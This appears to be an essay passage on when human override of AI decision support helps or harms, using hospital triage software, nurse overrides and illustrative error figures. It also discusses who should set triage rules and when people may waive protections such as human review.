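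Stating a preference does not give workers the power to act on it. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that such studies mainly examine what workers want AI to do, not the authority and accountability structures they must work within once an employer has installed it. The scale also leaves out people affected by the work. For example, a loan officer could take part in every step of refusing Ana a loan and still give her no reasons.

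A preference for one level of human participation also doesn't show which level works best. *HAS-Bench* (2026) runs the same task at each level of the scale to isolate the effect of human participation. A hospital would need a similar comparison before it let staff override its software.

### A triage system that staff make less accurate

Hospital triage sorts patients by urgency. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes software that predicts a patient's risk of critical illness, emergency surgery and admission from age, vital signs, main complaint and other data. Within seconds, it recommends a level from 1, the most urgent, to 5, and shows the nurse the reasons for the recommendation. The nurse may choose a different level.

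Human judgement does not always improve a model's predictions. According to the medical information service epocrates, Nover and colleagues (2025) found that triage nurses predicted whether patients would be admitted with 81.6% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for a model. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model did not improve its performance.

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at an emergency department and 100 of them need urgent care. The software gets 90% of the cases right. At two hospitals, staff overrides reduce this to 87%, but with opposite effects on the sickest patients:

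| | Software alone | Hospital A, after overrides | Hospital B, after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients left waiting | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| Other patients moved ahead unnecessarily | 90 | 116 | 124 |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 87% | 87% |

Giving humans the final say endangers four more patients at hospital A and could lead to deaths. At hospital B, it protects four patients but lengthens the queue for urgent care. A hospital cannot tell from accuracy alone whether human final say is endangering its patients or protecting them.

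In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), physicians' real decisions about whether to hospitalise a patient were right only 55% of the time, while a simple rule based on a risk score was right 79% of the time. But the physicians hospitalised 99% of the patients who went on to have a serious problem, and the rule would have hospitalised only 73%. A more cautious version of the rule would have hospitalised 97% of these patients and was still right more often than the physicians, at 66%. A hospital can therefore change the rule's threshold as well as choose between physicians and software.

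It may also be unclear whether the human or the machine was right. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes an AI agent that graded readings from patients monitored at home. In 17 cases, it rated a reading at least two levels more serious than most clinicians did. Two physicians reviewed these cases and fully supported the agent's rating in 11 and partly supported it in the other 6. A hospital that treated the majority rating of its staff as correct would have counted all 17 as machine errors.

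At hospital A, a one-way override, which would let staff raise a patient's priority but not lower it, could preserve part of the human role. Suppose the software missed 10 urgent patients, and staff moved up 2 of them but moved down 6 others whom it had correctly marked as urgent. That would leave 14 urgent patients waiting, compared with 10 under the software alone and 8 under a one-way override. However, staff could no longer correct the software when it gave someone too high a priority, so this rule would not satisfy anyone who insists on a human final say in every case.

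The hospital also needs staff who can triage when the software fails. It could test their ability by having them assess recorded cases without it. Unaided practice on real patients would be more realistic, but at hospital A it would put those patients at higher risk to benefit future ones.

A patient who feels worse in the waiting room needs to be reassessed immediately. If 40 patients ask for this during a shift and each reassessment takes five minutes, a nurse spends more than three hours on them while others wait. The hospital could put patients with new symptoms first and leave full explanations until after treatment. It would also need a way for someone like Brad Smith, who cannot speak, to ask for help as quickly as everyone else.

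Collective power over software requires more than an off switch, because a hospital can come to depend on the software financially. After three emergency departments introduced the tool that Levin and colleagues studied, visits rose by 9.6% without extra staff, and revenue rose by $15.4 million. Some of the researchers work for the tool's maker, and a before-and-after comparison cannot establish that the software caused the whole rise. But a hospital that planned its budget around such a gain would find the software hard to give up, even if patients and nurses objected. A realistic test of whether the hospital could stop using the software would be to run the department without it for a day and check what ending the contract would cost.

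Ranking humans above machines does not settle any of these choices. The hospital cannot use it to decide whether the nurse or the software should sort the queue, because the patient is human too, and her interest is in getting the right care.

### Who should choose between the demands

Individual patients cannot choose the triage rule, because moving one patient forward makes others wait. Li and colleagues distinguish a system's beneficiaries, whose interests it should serve, from its principal, the person or institution with the authority to set its goals. In triage, the patients are the beneficiaries and the hospital is usually the principal, so it can decide without asking them how much risk they bear.

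Clinicians and statisticians are best placed to estimate how many urgent patients each rule would miss, but they have no special authority to decide how many extra minutes of waiting are worth accepting to avoid one such error. Patients and staff should share in that decision, for example through a public board that sees the error rates and can order changes. A majority should not be able to shift the errors onto a minority, so the board should also see separate results for groups such as people who cannot describe their symptoms.

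The user of a personal device should normally make the choice. Activists in the independent living movement have long argued that independence means directing the help one gets, not doing without it. A disabled woman who has an assistant dress her and spends the time saved on her job may have more control over her day than if she spent an hour buttoning a shirt. Similarly, a rule requiring Smith to type every word, meant to protect his agency, would leave him with less say in a conversation.

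Shao and colleagues state that higher levels on the Human Agency Scale are not inherently better. Disabled users show why, but they do not all want the same help, so each should be able to choose how much to accept.

### Whether a person may waive protection

The power to waive a claim seems natural on Darwall's account, because someone with the authority to make a claim can usually drop it. The victim in his example could tell the man standing on his foot to stay there.

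Deferring to a machine is not necessarily a loss. Sharma and colleagues note that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. Such relationships can do harm, especially without informed consent or adequate safeguards.

*HumanAgencyBench* is stricter and deducts points when a chatbot agrees to make an important decision for a simulated user, even though the user gives a reason for asking, such as stress. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that people should not rely on one brief exchange with today's chatbots for a decision like quitting a job. This is a sensible default when the chatbot knows almost nothing about the user, but it is harder to defend when someone has thought about two good jobs for months and wants help breaking the tie.

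A waiver deserves more respect if the person understands what she is giving up, has a real alternative, can change her mind and is the main person affected. Smith could let his app speak its top suggestion automatically when he is with friends, but require his confirmation when he talks to a doctor. He should be able to cancel the arrangement without relying on the app. A patient in severe pain who signs a form at the hospital entrance meets hardly any of these conditions. Some protections can also remain after consent. Under EU law, for example, a person who consents to an automated decision can still ask for human review.

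People cannot waive protections that belong to others. Even if a nurse trusts the software completely, she cannot waive her patients' right to a second look. A patient can decline an explanation for herself, but the hospital must still consider her interests.

Even valid waivers can affect people who did not agree to them. If 95% of patients gave up human review to be seen sooner, the hospital might dismiss the staff who provided it, and the other 5% could no longer get it. To keep that option available, the hospital would have to keep paying some reviewers, partly at the expense of the patients who had waived review.
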